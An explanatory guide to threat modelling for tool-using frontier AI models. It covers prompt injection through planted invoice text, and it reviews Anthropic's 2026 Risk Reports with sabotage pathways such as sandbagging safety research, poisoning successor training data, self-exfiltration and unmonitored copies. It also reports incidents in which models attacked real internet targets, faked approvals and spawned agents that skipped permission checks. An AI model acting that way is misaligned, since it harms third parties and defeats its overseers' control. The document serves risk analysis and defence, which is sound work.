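# How to write a threat model for a tool-using frontier AI model across several harm domains

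## What a threat model is and what this one must cover

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause harm with a system, the steps involved, and the obstacles to them. The practice of writing one, called threat modelling, comes from computer security, where engineers use it to find weaknesses in a design while it is still easy to change. AI companies took it up around 2023, when they began to publish policies on severe risks. They use it to decide which of a new model's abilities require extra safeguards.

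Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are harder to write a threat model for than most software. Unlike a payroll program, which has one job, a frontier model can draft contracts and look for bugs in server code, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. The abilities that help a biologist or a security engineer would also help someone with worse intentions. Once a company connects the model to its email and payment systems, errors and abuse also have consequences outside the chat window.

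### The four questions

Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces threat modeling to Microsoft, where employees had written about threats to the company's products as early as 1999. Between 2006 and 2014, he reduced the method to four questions: what is being worked on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the analysis was done well.

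They look too simple to be a method, so a small example helps. Suppose a company lets a model read invoices that suppliers mail in and prepare the payments.

*What are we working on?* The answer here is a sketch with three boxes: mail comes in from outside, the model reads it, and money goes out. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" brings the whole system into the analysis, including the finished parts, and the team ends up reopening old decisions. "AI in the finance department" would be too broad an answer for the same reason.

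The second question is *What can go wrong?* A fraudster could send an invoice with a line of text instructing the model to replace the supplier's account number with another. This is called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Checklists such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for six classes of attack, can help answer this question. Shostack has written a book on STRIDE but leaves it out of the question so that people who have never heard of it can answer.

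*What are we going to do about it?* The company can reduce the risk by having a clerk confirm every changed account number, eliminate it by removing the model's access to payments, transfer it by buying insurance, or accept it, perhaps for small sums. Shostack treats making the fixes as separate work, and wants a record of what the team decided against and why.

*Did we do a good job?* This question began as a near-mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It now covers whether the work was effective and worth the time. For the invoices, the obvious test is to send some doctored ones and count the payments the model prepares.

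Shostack has also written that the industry's consensus methods rest on his four questions, though he is not a neutral judge of that. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, uses almost the same four, but he calls the group colleagues, so it is weak independent confirmation. In the Manifesto, the last question is whether the job was "good enough". Shostack objects that nobody can easily say what good enough would be. He seems right about severe harms, because a team that has seen no catastrophe yet has learned little about whether its analysis would have prevented one.

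### From software to frontier models

Ordinary threat modelling treats software as the target of an attack. A frontier model can be a target, but attackers can also use it to harm others, and it can do damage that nobody asked for, so the method had to be extended somewhat.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the fullest short description of this extended form of threat modelling. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The process starts with preliminary research and talks with experts to find severe risks worth a closer look. Specialists then study each risk through forecasts, surveys, workshops, comparisons with older technologies and tabletop exercises, in which participants play through how an attack might unfold. The central step is to map the pathways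 from the model to the harm. Analysts narrow a broad fear such as "chemical weapons" to something they can examine, such as help with *known* chemical weapons for people of low or moderate skill. A finished scenario lists the tasks the adversary must complete, the model abilities that would help, and the other tools involved. Developers then design tests and safeguards around that scenario.

This is the companies' account of their own practice, and the Forum offers no evidence that the process catches what it should. The Forum does acknowledge the difficulty that aviation and nuclear engineers can often count past failures, while numbers for frontier AI, where they exist, tend to come from expert opinion.

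The Forum describes two directions in which an analyst can work. The first is backward from a severe outcome. A biological attack, for example, requires somebody to obtain a dangerous agent, produce enough of it, keep it viable and release it. For each step, the analyst asks who can do it today, what usually stops people, and whether a model would change that. The second is forward from an ability. If a new model has become good at finding flaws in software, a criminal could use it to attack a hospital's network. Less obviously, if the same model lacked a password it needed for an honest task, it might find a flaw that lets it in anyway.

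The Forum says that good threat modelling combines the two. Judging from the examples, working backward keeps attention on outcomes that matter but covers only disasters that someone has already thought of. Working forward turns up surprises, though many are trivial. For a model with tools, working forward probably deserves more time than it usually gets, since every new connection gives the model a new ability.

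Organisations use different terms for threat modelling. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, describes threat models as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm. It also shows that companies use them to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said that further safeguards are required. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, describes much the same activity, also based on pathways to harm, but calls it "systemic risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

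### The system, and three sources of harm

This threat model covers a frontier model with three kinds of tool access. A browser lets it read and use websites. Code execution lets it write and run programs. Connectors let it read or change data in company systems such as mail, documents, tickets and payments, usually with an employee's credentials. The model runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool, reading the result and choosing again. A model running this way is an agent, and everything it can read, change or contact with its access is its reach. Tools matter to a threat model because they may let the model take steps it could otherwise only describe.

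Harm can start in three places.

- **A malicious user.** The person giving the instructions wants the harm, and the model supplies knowledge or labour. The would-be weapon maker and the criminal with a hospital in his sights belong here.
- **An outside attacker who hijacks the model.** The user is innocent. The attacker may have no account and may never speak to the model directly; he plants text where the model will read it, as in the invoice case.
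- **The model itself.** Nobody asks for the harm. An engineer tells an agent to repair a failing test, the agent comes across an administrator's password in a shared document, and it uses the password to change a live server. This is unauthorised action: the model acts outside the authority it was given. The definition requires no malice and no settled view on whether models have goals.

A threat model that covers only one of these will lead to the wrong safeguards for the other two. A filter that blocks dangerous questions may stop a malicious user, but it would not help with the clerk's invoices, because the clerk never asks a dangerous question and the company wants the model to read mail and prepare payments. Vetting customers does not stop an attacker who is not a customer. Limiting what the agent can access and do helps a good deal against hijacking and unauthorised action, but very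 little against a person who only wants information.

Published policies cover these threats unevenly. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, all list some form of misuse, and five also list loss of control, misalignment or the model's own autonomy. None lists the hijacking of a deployed model under its own heading. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar gap. It defines threat modelling around "threat actors" who exploit AI, and its three areas of consensus are weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour. A reasonable explanation is that these policies deal with catastrophes, while a hijacked mail assistant looks like ordinary computer security. But a company that switches on the connectors has to deal with misuse, misalignment and hijacking. Some laboratories have since published broader sets of threats, including Anthropic in its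 2026 Risk Reports.

### Pathways, bottlenecks and added risk

A harm pathway is an ordered list of steps from a starting point to a stated harm. A worry such as "hackers could misuse the model" becomes a pathway when someone writes down who the hackers are, what they do first, what they need next and what damage results.

The bottleneck is the step that most often makes the pathway fail, and it deserves most of the attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pathway has four steps, and a person who has reached each step gets through it with probability 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The chance of completing all four is the product, about 6.5 percent. If a model makes the first step certain, the total rises to only 7.2 percent. If it instead raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.5, the total rises to about 32 percent. A test showing that a model gives excellent help with an easy step is therefore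 weak evidence about risk. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other means available. If a novice with a search engine and a library succeeds 2 times in 100, and a novice who also has the model succeeds 5 times in 100, the uplift is three percentage points. Uplift is always specific to a kind of person and a task, so the same model could give a student a great deal of uplift and an experienced virologist none.

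Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. For misuse, it depends on how much uplift the model gives, how many people are likely to attempt harm, and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also covers harms with no wrongdoer, such as an agent deleting a database that nobody told it to touch. The company didn't bear that risk before it deployed the agent.

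Both measures depend on what "without it" means, and companies define it differently. Some compare a new model with whatever is already available, including rival models. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem with this "risk creep". If five successive models each add two percentage points to a novice's chance of success, each may look harmless compared with the one before, even though together they add ten points. A baseline fixed in the past avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help, in the version METR quotes, compares the model with the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, and it can hold one developer to a standard that its competitors ignore. A short threat model should name the baseline every time and give results against both kinds of baseline when they differ.

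### The eight fields of a pathway entry

A concise threat model consists mostly of pathway entries in one format, so that a reader can compare a weapons pathway with a fraud pathway. Eight fields are enough for each entry. The table shows them filled in for the invoice case, which is invented.

| Field | What to write | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Malicious user, outside attacker who hijacks the model, or the model itself | Outside attacker |
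| Starting point | What that source has at the outset: skill, money, access | A fraudster who can send mail to the company and has no login |
| Steps | The ordered events, ending in a stated harm | Doctored invoice arrives; model reads it; model follows the planted text; model prepares a payment to the wrong account; clerk approves; money leaves |
| Tools needed | The access each step relies on | Mail connector (read), payments connector (prepare) |
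| Bottleneck | The step most likely to fail | The clerk's approval |
| Evidence | Tests, incidents or expert judgement, with dates | A trial with doctored invoices on a test copy, and the number of bad payments prepared |
| Safeguards | Each measure, and the step it acts on | Clerk phones the supplier about any changed account number (approval); model may pay known accounts only (preparation) |
| Remaining uncertainty | What could overturn the conclusion | Whether clerks still check after months of correct payments |

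The starting point needs its own field because "malicious user" covers both a lone novice and a state laboratory, and they get stuck at different steps. The evidence field should include the kind of evidence, because an expert's guess and a controlled trial may both produce the figure "10 percent", and a reader who can't tell them apart will trust the guess too much. The last field contains the most important point in the example, since the whole conclusion depends on a tired person reading carefully, yet writers are tempted to leave this field empty.

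### Who now requires this analysis

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes. The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

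Under the European Commission's chapter, a company that signs the Code develops scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, models how the risk could materialise, and estimates the probability and severity of harm in numbers or in words. Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company reports the results to the EU's AI Office, together with its assumptions about how others will build the model into their systems. Evaluators must test the model with tool access that matches its expected use. The company must update its report if access to additional tools materially undermines its earlier case that the risks are acceptable. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

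California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is binding. Its duties, set out in AGORA's archive copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall mainly on developers that have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses its models against them and applies safeguards. It must also publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a new model. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The section listing these duties does not contain the term "threat model", but it is hard to see how anyone could set a threshold for catastrophic risk without a pathway to catastrophe in mind.

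SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". On a plain reading, the oversight condition excludes an intrusion that a human criminal supervises closely. The definition also excludes information that anyone can find in similar form outside AI models, which amounts to a marginal-risk test whose baseline excludes other AI models. Most thefts of a single company's email would fall far below the damage threshold, so a developer that modelled only the risks SB 53 covers would miss the harm its own connectors make most likely.

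The rules are also changing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after its own models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. New York and Illinois now have frontier-AI laws too, according to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). In November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). A threat model that cites any of these laws should give the date of the version it relies on.

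## How one laboratory sets out several threats: Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published two threat models in 2026 that are detailed enough to learn from. The February *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) is about a hundred pages long, and its successor, published on 14 August, is 186 pages. Anthropic wrote both under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling catastrophic risk. It rewrote that policy in February and committed to assessing the risk from all its deployed models together (Anthropic, 2026).

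A system card accompanies a single new model, while a Risk Report covers every model the company runs, including those only staff use, along with the company's security, its monitoring and the filters on its public products. This broader scope is probably better for assessing a model with tools, since a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with an administrator's credentials.

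### Four threats, one set of fields

In February, Anthropic chose four threats and answered the same questions about each: what the threat is, which models matter, what they can do, what safeguards exist, what comes next, and how large the risk is. The table condenses Anthropic's summary.

| Threat | What the models could do | Safeguards | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage: a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, which makes a later catastrophe likelier | Staff used them heavily for coding and data generation; Anthropic saw no consistent dangerous goals | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
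| Automated research: models speed up technical fields so much that power shifts within or between nations, or people lose control | Long software tasks to a high standard; far from fully automating research | Tracking of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons, in the hands of individuals or small groups with few resources | High levels of biology and chemistry knowledge | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, searches for jailbreaks, protection against theft of the model | Very low but not negligible |
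| Novel chemical or biological weapons, made by better-resourced teams | Not yet enough to help such a team | Tracking of ability | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

A classifier here is a separate model that reads a conversation and can block it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training.

Describing every threat under the same fields makes it easier to compare them and notice things a reader could easily miss in four separate essays. For example, novel weapons have the worst rating but the shortest list of safeguards. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help a project to develop such weapons, so the rating rests almost entirely on that judgement. The classifiers against known weapons presumably help a little too.

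Weapons take up two rows because a person working alone and a team with expert support have different starting points, so a single rating would not be accurate for either. Anthropic left out radiological and nuclear weapons because the main obstacle there is access to materials, whereas a model supplies knowledge.

Anthropic also assesses the size of each risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk is how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Absolute risk matters because, if five laboratories all leave the same weakness unfixed, each can truthfully claim to add almost nothing to the risk from the other four. In February, Anthropic gave the same answer on both measures for sabotage and for automated research, so using two measures didn't change its conclusions. The distinction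 is still easy to copy, and it's the simplest remedy for the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum worries about.

The automated-research row has the weakest support. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none thought that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ruling out entry-level research ability, and it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another set. METR, which saw some non-public material for its outside review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also less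 confident by August, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvement. In general, the evidence field should note how close a model is to a test's maximum score, because the test cannot show how far the model's ability exceeds that maximum.

### Eight pathways to sabotage

Sabotage is the threat that depends most on tools, since a model without access to anything has little to tamper with. Anthropic divides it into eight pathways, each ending at an intermediate event, such as a hidden flaw in the company's code, that would make a catastrophe easier to cause later. This is a sensible place to stop, because staff can look for a hidden flaw but cannot test for a catastrophe.

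In the table, "how often" is the number of times the model would have to misbehave, and "how hard" is the difficulty of the hardest single action. The last two columns give Anthropic's February grades for two reasons not to worry: that the model is unlikely to try, and that monitoring would catch it if it did.

| Pathway | How often / how hard | Unlikely to try | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model quietly does poor work on safety research, again and again | High / low | Strong | Weak |
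| 2. It wrecks a few well-chosen safety experiments or systems | Low / high | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3. It hides weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Low / high | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4. It plants harmful examples in the training data of its successors | Moderate / moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| 5. It copies a model to an outside server and runs it there | Low / high | Moderate | Moderate |
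| 6. It keeps an unmonitored copy of itself running inside the company | Moderate / high | Moderate | Weak |
| 7. It sabotages research at another major AI developer | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| 8. It slants the information that reaches government decision-makers | High / moderate | Strong | Weak |

Which safeguard matters most for a pathway depends on its entry in the "how often / how hard" column. If the pathway needs constant misbehaviour, tests before release should have revealed the model's inclination to misbehave, so a clean assessment of its behaviour is strong evidence against that pathway. If it needs a few very difficult actions, the model will probably bungle some of them, and Anthropic argues that a handful of detected attempts would be enough for it to withdraw the model or monitor it much more closely.

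Neither argument would cover a pathway that needs only one or two easy actions, and the list contains no such pathway. That omission may be right for research sabotage, but such pathways are common for an agent with company credentials. Deleting a live database, for example, takes a single command. Anyone who adapts the list for a company that uses connectors should add at least one pathway of this kind.

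The eight pathways can serve as a checklist because each specifies an event and the access it requires, so readers elsewhere can check whether their own agent has that access. For pathway 3, the question is whether an agent can get code into the main codebase without a person reading it. In February, Anthropic could answer that humans reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the August report that humans no longer do most of those reviews. If so, the answer changed within six months, which is a good argument for dating each answer.

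The grades also show where to spend money. Pathway 6, which covers unmonitored copies of a model inside the company, has the weakest pair of grades, "moderate" and "weak", and Anthropic's summary lists no other moderate or strong reason for comfort. By Anthropic's account, then, it was the least well guarded of the eight pathways.

February's report also names the claims its argument about sabotage depends on and gives an example of what would undermine each one. One example is the release of a newly fine-tuned model for broad use without a fresh audit. Another is a model working in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of what it does. A third is a score above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. Such a list is worth copying. It is much more useful than a promise to review the document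 regularly, because an outsider can sometimes tell when one of these things has happened.

thezvi raises a serious objection to treating the eight pathways as complete, comparing the problem to testing a model on questions it has already seen. If a company builds its defences around eight listed dangers, success against those is little evidence that it can handle a ninth. In February Anthropic made the more modest claim that the eight, together with other pathways that share their risk factors and mitigations, cover the vast majority of the risk. That is easier to believe, though the events of the summer cast some doubt on it.

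### What changed in August

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe caused by misaligned model behaviour from "very low" to "low". The estimate had already risen slightly in the spring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes an interim update on Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, that put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

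Anthropic attributed the August change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points mainly to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. AISI had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for it.

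In its published assessment of its models' incidents in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic describes the behaviour as misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise. In one transcript, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The model still attacked when researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer. The narrowness somewhat reduces concern about hidden ambitions, but it does not reduce the harm to the owner of the attacked server.

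Anthropic said that its formal arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that it raised the rating because it had become less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people at the company disagreed about the change. thezvi thinks the rating should be at least "low" and leans towards "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined the scale's levels.

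The more interesting problem is that the incidents don't fit any of the eight pathways. All eight concern tampering with an AI developer or a government, and none covers a model attacking a third party's computer to finish a task. The evidence that changed the rating therefore came from outside the pathways that were supposed to determine it, and Anthropic had to adjust the rating by hand. That was better than leaving it unchanged, but it would have been better to add a ninth pathway for attacks of this kind.

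Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the threat. In February, the sabotage chapter included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes. The August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, as thezvi points out, and concentrates on misaligned behaviour. An incident in the August report shows the drawback of the narrower definition. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with a setting that skips permission checks. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use or the new agents. Staff found out only because one of the new agents deleted a large number of computing jobs.

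Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, according to ai.rud.is. It has no monitoring record, which is the only evidence that could settle the matter. If Anthropic is right, the incident was a mistake and falls outside the August definition; otherwise it falls inside. A company's threat model should probably avoid drawing a boundary between these cases. "Unauthorised action", as defined earlier, covers both, and both need the same safeguard, which is to prevent an agent from switching off its own permission checks.

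Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. According to The Next Web, the old wording covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous people, while the new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August Anthropic accepted that its models might give such people significant uplift, but held that they did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader who compares the February and August verdicts without knowing about the revision will think the models changed less than they did.

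### Eleven months without classifiers

The most instructive failure in the August report involves the classifiers that Anthropic relies on heavily to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its known-weapons threat model.

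A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, which concealed the failure.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written in that period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either good or harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated work. The search is fairly good evidence about what happened in that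 period. It depends on one model's ability to recognise misuse, but the model flagged hundreds of red-teaming transcripts, so it could recognise at least some attempts to draw out harmful answers.

The result reflects poorly on the February threat model, though. Anthropic now says it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it has corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The February chapter listed safeguards by type, including real-time classifiers, monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme. An appendix on sabotage did mention that screening for bioweapons work covered internal traffic "heavily but not universally", but this was far from the weapons chapter and did not mention contractors.

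An entry organised by ways of reaching the model would have had a better chance. The table below organises the known-weapons threat this way, using what Anthropic disclosed in February and August.

| Way to reach a model | Screening for biological misuse | Who vets the people |
|---|---|---|
| Public products with the strongest models | Blocking classifiers | Open to customers |
| Public products with older, weaker models | Safety training, no classifiers in the listed protections | Open to customers |
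| Customers exempt from the classifiers | Classifiers off for approved users | Anthropic, by hand |
| Anthropic staff | Monitoring of most internal traffic | Anthropic, as employer |
| Contractors at outside vendors | None until April 2026, and no record of flags | The vendors |

The last row looks alarming once written down, but it is easy to leave out. The "starting point" field of a pathway entry helps, because an analyst who asks how a malicious person might reach the model without passing a classifier will soon think of getting a job. Anthropic now accepts that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

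Two simple checks would have caught the failure even if the table had been wrong. One is to send a harmless test message, designed to trigger the classifier, through every route and see whether it gets blocked. The other is to count flags by route. Red-teamers were working on these platforms, and their work is meant to trigger flags, so a count of zero should have prompted someone to check whether the classifier was running there.

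The same route had a second weakness. A few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the access had lasted so long, Anthropic concludes that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely, which seems right. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request an outside review of these reports, but as of August the trust had not done so.

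### Which threats deserve a row

Every threat model leaves out most dangers, and the choice of which to include can matter more than what it says about them. Anthropic gives its criteria for this choice in an appendix. It looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or mild, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also gives some weight to other factors, such as whether a threat would arrive with little warning.

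The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar test. A risk belongs in a frontier framework if it is marginal, severe and credible, and if the harm would be fast or irreversible. The last condition excludes slow harms that a company can notice and repair, which is reasonable for a document about emergencies.

Severity is the hardest criterion to apply. California's SB 53 sets its threshold in casualties and dollars. Anthropic declines to use any statutory definition in its Risk Reports and deals with the SB 53 thresholds in separate documents. For sabotage, it gives the example of an increase of half or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. This is closer to what Anthropic fears than California's threshold is, but much harder to use, because nobody can measure it and two careful people could disagree completely about whether the same incident meets it. A company writing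 its own threat model should set a threshold in money, people harmed or days of lost service, low enough to include the thefts and deletions that its connectors make possible.

Cyberattack is the most conspicuous omission from Anthropic's four threats. The European code makes it compulsory to cover cyberattack, and OpenAI tracks it in its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The usual defence of the omission is that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own. Anthropic's historical criterion also supports leaving it out, since criminals have been breaking into networks for decades without causing anything on the scale of a pandemic. thezvi understands the argument but still finds the omission odd.

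The August report makes the omission harder to defend. ai.rud.is observes that offensive cyber ability has no chapter, rating or threshold, yet is a factor in the new misalignment rating, the monitoring, the data-retention plans and the security of the models. Anthropic still responded to the danger when tests showed that Mythos 5 was a large step up in offensive skill. It held the model back from general release and later offered the public Fable 5, the same model with broader classifiers. But without a published rating, outsiders cannot compare the danger from one report to the next, which is the main reason to publish one.

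Hijacking by an outside attacker is only a small part of the scheme. The August report considers an attacker who uses prompt injection to take over an agent with broad internet access and an exemption from the classifiers, then uses it to work on biological weapons. Anthropic rates meaningful help by this route as extremely unlikely. Its best argument is that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could already make money by running ordinary work on them for free, and no large operation of that kind has come to light. This is fairly persuasive about weapons, but it applies much less to the more ordinary harm of a hijacked agent sending out its own company's files, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Anthropic also reports that it has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against a customer's own systems, data and staff. Those attacks matter a great deal to the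 customer, but they have no row in the table either.

OpenAI has also had a dispute over persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and chose to handle it through its rules on model behaviour and its limits on political use. The European code, by contrast, made harmful manipulation a compulsory risk category. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, so its list of tracked risks may change again.

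AI systems can change people's minds in conversation, but that alone does not put persuasion back on the list, because many steps separate a changed mind from a catastrophe. By the Forum's test, persuasion looks credible, and probably marginal too, because one model can talk to many people at once. Someone still has to write the pathway from persuasion to catastrophe before we can judge whether the harm would be severe and whether it would come too fast to correct.

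## What tools add: the same model with and without them

A model that can only chat can't copy files or change code, so several of Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways are impossible for it. A pathway entry needs more detail than a general statement that tools make the model more dangerous. Its writer needs to know which fields change when a company gives the model a browser or a mail connector, and how good the evidence for the change is.

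Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, point out that a browsing agent may handle passwords, API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a site. The agent reads a page before choosing each step, so text on a stranger's website can influence its next action, which it may take while logged in as the user.

### Six ways tools change a pathway

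The table sorts the changes by their main effect. The examples are invented.

| Main effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new starting point | Outside text enters the model's instructions | A supplier's email contains a planted line, and the agent that reads the inbox follows it. |
| An easier bottleneck | Advice becomes action | A chat model can tell a swindler how to set up fake shop accounts, while an agent with a browser fills in the forms. |
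| An easier bottleneck | Running code lets the model test and correct its work | A script fails, and the agent reads the error message and repairs it, which the user could not have done. |
| A greater harm | The model inherits credentials | An agent with orders to tidy one folder works under an account that can delete all of them. |
| A greater harm | Many copies run at once | One fraudster has fifty agents write to fifty pensioners on the same morning. |
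| Less time to respond | A human step that used to catch errors disappears | A bookkeeper used to notice duplicate invoices while typing them in, and now nobody types them in. |

Some of these changes have more than one effect. Inherited credentials also create a new starting point for unauthorised action, because a model can't act on a system it can't reach. Running many copies both multiplies the damage and leaves less time to respond.

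A new starting point needs a new pathway entry, because the entry for malicious users won't cover an outsider who plants text in an invoice. The other effects usually mean revising an existing entry. People probably forget the effect on time. A weekly review may be a decent safeguard when a clerk makes thirty payments a week, but it's close to useless when an agent makes thirty in a minute.

When OpenAI released Operator, a model that uses a web browser as a person would, it considered three sources of harm similar to the ones used here. They were a harmful user, a harmful mistake by the model and an adversarial website, according to a passage that Dentosal quotes on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists refusals, monitoring and confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards. Confirmation prompts restore the human step that automation removed, but they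 work only as long as people read them.

### Refusals in conversation and on a desktop

Tools can also affect whether a model helps at all. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a small pilot that tested this. Anthropic normally tests its models with an automated auditor, a second model that plays the user, invents tools and files, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The main audit ran about 2,400 of these investigations per model. In the pilot, the auditor could also give the model under test a sandboxed desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program, and put files there for the model to find.

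Anthropic saw kinds of misuse when its models operated a desktop that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case, Opus 4.6 filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. In another, it helped with the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same environment, so the weakness predates Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective when a model operates a graphical interface.

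The evidence is thin. Anthropic gives neither the number of investigations nor a rate, and it doesn't describe giving the model the same request in chat and on the desktop, so readers can't tell how large the gap is. The severity is also a little unclear, because Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model summarises the finding as knowing support "in small ways" for chemical weapon development and other grave crimes, which sounds milder than detailed instructions.

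Still, the spreadsheet case is useful because the tool added nothing to what the model could do. A recipe is equally useful to a poisoner in a chat window or a spreadsheet cell, but the model was more likely to write it in the spreadsheet. A plausible explanation is that most refusal training takes place in conversation, while a half-filled spreadsheet looks like clerical work. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that a refusal rate measured in chat holds for every interface it offers.

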